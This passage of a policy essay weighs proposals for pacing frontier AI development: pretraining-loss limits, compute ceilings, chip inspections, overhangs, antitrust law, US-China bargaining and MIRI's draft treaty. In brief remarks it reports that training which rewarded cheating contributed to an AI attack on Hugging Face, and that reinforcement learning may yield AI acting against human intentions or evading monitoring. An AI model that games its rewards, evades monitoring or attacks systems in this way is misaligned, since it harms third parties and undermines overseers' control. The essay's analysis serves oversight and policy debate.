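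Most importantly, it leaves out reinforcement learning. The scores in the following table come from Anthropic's capability index, as reported in the Chinese news article *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The approximate losses come from *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), an AI-written Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
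| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to oaoage.

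The omission matters even more over a longer period. Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved in that time. It would restrict the company much more now, because its loss has been falling quickly since GPT-5.3.

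Kaplan also objects that a company can make its loss look worse without weakening its model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an absurd example. A model that could never produce the letter Z would have an infinite loss on any text containing one, because it gives that letter a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. It may also be unclear what counts as a trick, since a company could have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which would also change its loss.

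Differences in how companies divide text into tokens can distort the comparison even if nobody cheats. Davidmanheim observed that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Two models that predict a passage equally well might each have a total loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and only the second appears to have entered Pachocki's danger zone. Measuring loss per character would solve this problem. Larsen and colleagues also think a third party could fairly easily prepare one set of texts for testing every company.

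The remaining drawback is that companies facing a limit on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that acts against human intentions. 凤凰网科技 reported that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. OpenAI also said that training that had rewarded cheating was partly to blame for the attack on Hugging Face. A limit on loss alone could therefore slow progress but make some of it more dangerous.

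Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki had already allowed for "other measurements", so the two men disagree less than it may seem. A company would find it harder to evade four limits than one. But if each limit had an independent 5% chance of stopping a harmless model, the chance that at least one would stop it would be 19%.

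Larsen and colleagues conclude that a limit on loss would help even on its own, if a reasonable third party enforced it. Pachocki did not say who would enforce it. Larsen and colleagues prefer other ways of slowing down, partly because they think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

In this exchange, rivals also cooperated on a small scale without a treaty. OpenAI released sensitive data, and Anthropic released its own 12 days later. Two players with assurance-game payoffs might begin to build trust this way, although publishing data is a far smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying a model.

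### Limits on computing power

Computing power is easier to measure than capability because it depends on how many chips a developer uses and for how long. But the amount a powerful model needs keeps changing. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, and many with far fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier. A ceiling of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law, would have allowed them all. MacAskill's joint project would require permission only above 10^27 operations.

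A fixed ceiling would also need regular updating, like the thresholds for a joint project. If the computing power needed for a given level of capability fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years a developer could use 10^26 operations to achieve what would have taken nine times as many at the start. The parties would have to lower the ceiling by two-thirds each year to keep capability where it was.

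An agreement could instead limit how much computing power each company uses to make AI more capable, as in Gan's model of three companies. Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to define this kind of work in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* Experts have to be able to agree on how to apply the definition, and a limit based on it has to slow progress even if companies relabel their work. Counting everything a company does would meet these requirements, but would leave no spare computing power for safety research or for giving outsiders access to models. Westover and Sheffield therefore exempt some of this work and treat doubtful cases as capability research. They worry less about activities that need little computing power.

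A company could cheat by disguising capability research as safety research, which is exempt. If the limit for capability research were 20% of the company's computing power, and it disguised another 10% as safety work, it would be using 50% more than the agreement allowed. Some research also serves both purposes. For instance, better methods for making a model follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful to customers.

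Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies allocate their computing power, how much of their AI research is done by AI, and how well they oversee their AI agents. Anthropic has released its own figures and expects them to change if companies agree to pace development. Rivals can learn about a company's conduct as well as its ability from these figures. Judging by the race models, information about conduct is safer to share than information about ability.

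### How to check compliance

Inspectors can look for evidence of a forbidden training run on the chips and within the company. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed having chips save occasional snapshots of the models they were training, which inspectors could later compare with the developer's account of its training runs. If inspectors checked one in every thousand chips at random, they would almost certainly find at least one of the 10,000 chips in a large forbidden run. With 1,000 chips in the run, the chance falls to 63%, and with 100 chips, to about 10%. Random checks therefore work best against large projects, and become less useful if developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

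These agreements also depend on knowing where the chips are. Smugglers appear to have moved $3 billion worth of chips through Malaysia, which would be 100,000 chips at $30,000 each. If each chip carried out 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month. A data centre holding them all would need as much electricity as roughly 100,000 American homes, so satellite images and power records might still reveal it. Splitting the chips among many sites would make them harder to find but would also slow the training.

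People working inside a company can discover things that chips don't record, such as a plan to disguise capability research. They can also monitor models that the public doesn't know about. 机器之心 noticed that Anthropic's December charts included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Outsiders learned of the August model about four months later, so an agreement that covered only released products would miss these models.

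METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests what embedded evaluators could report. Anthropic redacted some material, but METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to say whether its findings depended on what was redacted. Such a report might satisfy OpenAI, which METR has also investigated. The Chinese government has much less reason to trust an American nonprofit whose reports Anthropic can redact.

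If China and the United States sent their own inspectors instead, each would risk teaching the other how to copy its models. They could reduce this risk by restricting inspectors to a few agreed questions, such as whether any run had exceeded the limit, and using equipment that revealed only the answers. But each would then have to trust the equipment, and would want its own experts to help build it.

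### What happens when a limit ends

A limit can create risks even if everyone obeys it. Larsen and colleagues warn that if companies keep discovering better training methods during a slowdown but cannot use them, they will accumulate unused progress, which researchers call an overhang. A thief could steal these methods, or a company could use them to break the agreement.

An agreement might hold AI capability at a fixed level for a year while research continued at its normal speed. If a new model takes three months to train, a company that then broke the limit could make a year's progress in those three months. It might make less, because its researchers would have worked without the better AI that the limit prevented. Its rivals would still have only three months to discover the training run and respond.

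Other kinds of slowdown have the same problem. A company that moves computing power from capability research to safety can move it back, and it can switch on a model that it trained but agreed not to use. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time prevented. They would prefer a limit that also covered research into better training methods, although such research is harder to detect than a large training run. Parties could also lift the limit gradually.

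A common ceiling also lets slower developers catch up, so several may reach the limit together. In the 2013 model, developers that know each other's capabilities take the greatest risks when those capabilities are equal. Lifting the ceiling without another agreement could therefore start a more dangerous race than the one it interrupted. Pachocki's plan for successive limits would avoid this if the companies agreed on each new limit before they reached the old one.

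The threatened response to a breach also has to be believable. If one company cheats and the others resume racing, they punish it but also increase the danger to themselves. Fines, or a temporary ban on buying chips, would put the burden on the company that cheated. Only governments can impose these penalties, and they would have to act before the company gained enough from its lead to ignore the penalties.

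### Competition law

American companies could break the law by agreeing to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat agreements to limit production as illegal without considering whether they had benefits. A promise between OpenAI and Anthropic to delay better models might look very similar to them, which helps explain why Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they need government support.

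A safety motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unsafe. The reason for this strictness is that companies allowed to coordinate for safety might also agree to delay safety improvements. In 1969 the major American carmakers settled a government lawsuit accusing them of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce pollution.

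Cooperating on safety tests carries much less legal risk than agreeing to delay products, and companies are allowed to jointly ask Congress for a law. Each company could also adopt a limit by itself, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal. Companies can legally make the same decision independently, but a court may infer a secret agreement from their private messages. A company can also drop a limit it set for itself whenever it likes, as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so its rivals gain little confidence from it.

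Companies that sign an agreement at the White House could still break antitrust law, because encouragement from officials does not exempt them. The Supreme Court ruled this in a 1940 case against oil companies. Congress could grant an exemption for specific safety limits, or a regulator could set the limits and require each company to obey. The second option would remove the need for any agreement between the companies and provide the penalties that the White House Accord lacks.

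### The American lead and the Chinese response

American critics such as Sacks argue that a slowdown would hand the lead to China, while Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, has argued that it would preserve the United States' lead. Either objection can be right, depending on the type of limit.

The table gives the gap in months of progress at normal speed. It starts from an assumed US lead of seven months, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap.

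| Agreement | Gap at the start | After 7 months | After 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Only the United States moves at half speed | 7 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Both move at half speed | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Both accept the current American level as a ceiling | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Sacks's objection applies to a slowdown by American companies alone, which would use up the lead in 14 months. The lead might last longer, because Chinese companies learn partly from American models and would have less to copy. The usual reply is to make the slowdown conditional on China's. But if both countries move at half speed, the Global Times objection applies, because the gap in capability stays the same and China would need 14 months instead of seven to reach the present American level. Amodei told American readers that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice their country's lead, which would confirm a Chinese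 official's suspicion.

China could catch up under a ceiling, which makes one easier for China to accept and harder for the United States. Still, the United States would keep its sevenfold advantage in computing power and could build a new lead if the agreement collapsed. An American government might accept that bargain if it feared losing control of AI more than it feared parity with China, but it would not if it wanted to dominate.

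Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that trade restrictions could also bring China to a deal. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a penalty of 2 for racing was enough to make holding back the better choice. Trade restrictions that lowered China's payoff by as much would have the same effect, but only if Washington removed them when China complied. If they stay in place whatever China does, they lower its payoffs for racing and for holding back equally, so it still does better by racing.

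American policy does not yet offer China that choice. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Permanent controls may help preserve the American lead, but they give China no reason to sign an agreement. Washington would have to decide whether keeping its lead or reaching an agreement mattered more. China would also have to believe an offer of relief, after seeing American chip policy change repeatedly. Lifting restrictions in stages, each after a successful inspection, could build confidence between the two governments. Export controls will probably give Washington less leverage as China makes more of its own chips.

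Amodei's plan to coordinate first among democracies would produce rules quickly, but countries outside the group would have had no part in writing them. In reply to an earlier essay of his, the Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that control of such a large danger cannot be limited to one coalition. It proposes a process in the UN General Assembly to develop verification that could work between distrustful rivals, with a leading role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks. An international body would eventually certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. This process would give other countries a reason to regard the rules as fair, but the Baruch Plan's fate at the United Nations suggests that it would be slow and would still need the support of Washington and Beijing.

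### A treaty to stop

Pacing allows AI to keep improving, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think is too dangerous. In November 2025 they published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. OpenAI probably used about 20 times the permitted maximum to train GPT-4, released in 2023. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe.

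Anyone with a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations, so somebody with fewer could not easily break it. But the same 16 chips could reach 10^22 operations in 18 days, so some smaller runs would escape monitoring.

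The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, which would reduce the overhang that worries Larsen and colleagues. Countries could respond to violations with measures up to disabling another state's AI hardware, so the treaty includes a version of the sabotage threat that Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed. Unlike their proposal, it gives states agreed rules and inspections before anyone has to consider an attack.

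A near-total ban is easier to check than a speed limit in one respect, because inspectors who find a huge training run know it is illegal without having to judge whether it is too fast or whether the developer has met a safety milestone. Baruch made the same argument for giving one authority a monopoly over dangerous nuclear plants. The ban on research is much harder to enforce, because a useful idea can fit in an email and researchers can test many ideas with few chips. Governments would have to interview scientists, protect informants and watch people who might be doing nothing wrong.

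The treaty proposal acknowledges that governments lack the political will for it, and that better training methods could make its limits less effective. The treaty would also cost the leading companies far more income than pacing would. A treaty that China obeyed would address Amodei's worry about authoritarian states building AI first, but he also rejects a halt because he thinks developers can build AI safely.

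### Who sets the limits, and what they cost

Agreements between developers can protect the developers themselves. David Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, objects that agreements to pace development could let the leading companies write their own rules. The White House Accord lends this objection some support, because its signatories remain largely responsible for policing themselves.

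The dispute over loss shows how the choice of measure can favour one company even if everyone acts in good faith. Pachocki's per-token measure would make Anthropic appear closer to the limit than OpenAI. A limit based on Anthropic's capability index would stop a model such as o3, whose strength came from reinforcement learning, before it stopped GPT-4.5. Neither company should choose the measure alone. A regulator or an independent technical body could set it, using data from all the developers, and publish its reasons.

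The choice of rules also affects how easily newcomers can compete. A ceiling on capability restrains only the companies that have reached it, so it gives smaller rivals time to catch up. Requirements for audits, security and embedded evaluators cost every company money, which the leaders can more easily afford. Governments could reduce the leaders' advantage by applying the most expensive requirements to developers only once they approach the frontier.

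Restraint also has drawbacks for people outside the industry. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, thinks that handling AI well requires the ability to hold back its development when safety demands it, but he has also written about the drawbacks of restraint. A slowdown delays medical discoveries and other benefits. The authority needed to enforce it could become oppressive, particularly if officials monitor research as closely as MIRI's treaty would require. A slowdown that only careful developers obey also gives careless ones time to overtake them.

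About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a quarter of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to about 15 million more deaths, or about 0.2% of the world's population. The delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points. This comparison includes only people alive today and assumes that developers would use the year to make AI safer. Lorica relays Anthropic's warning that a limit on pretraining might lead them to spend the time finding better ways to train the next model instead.
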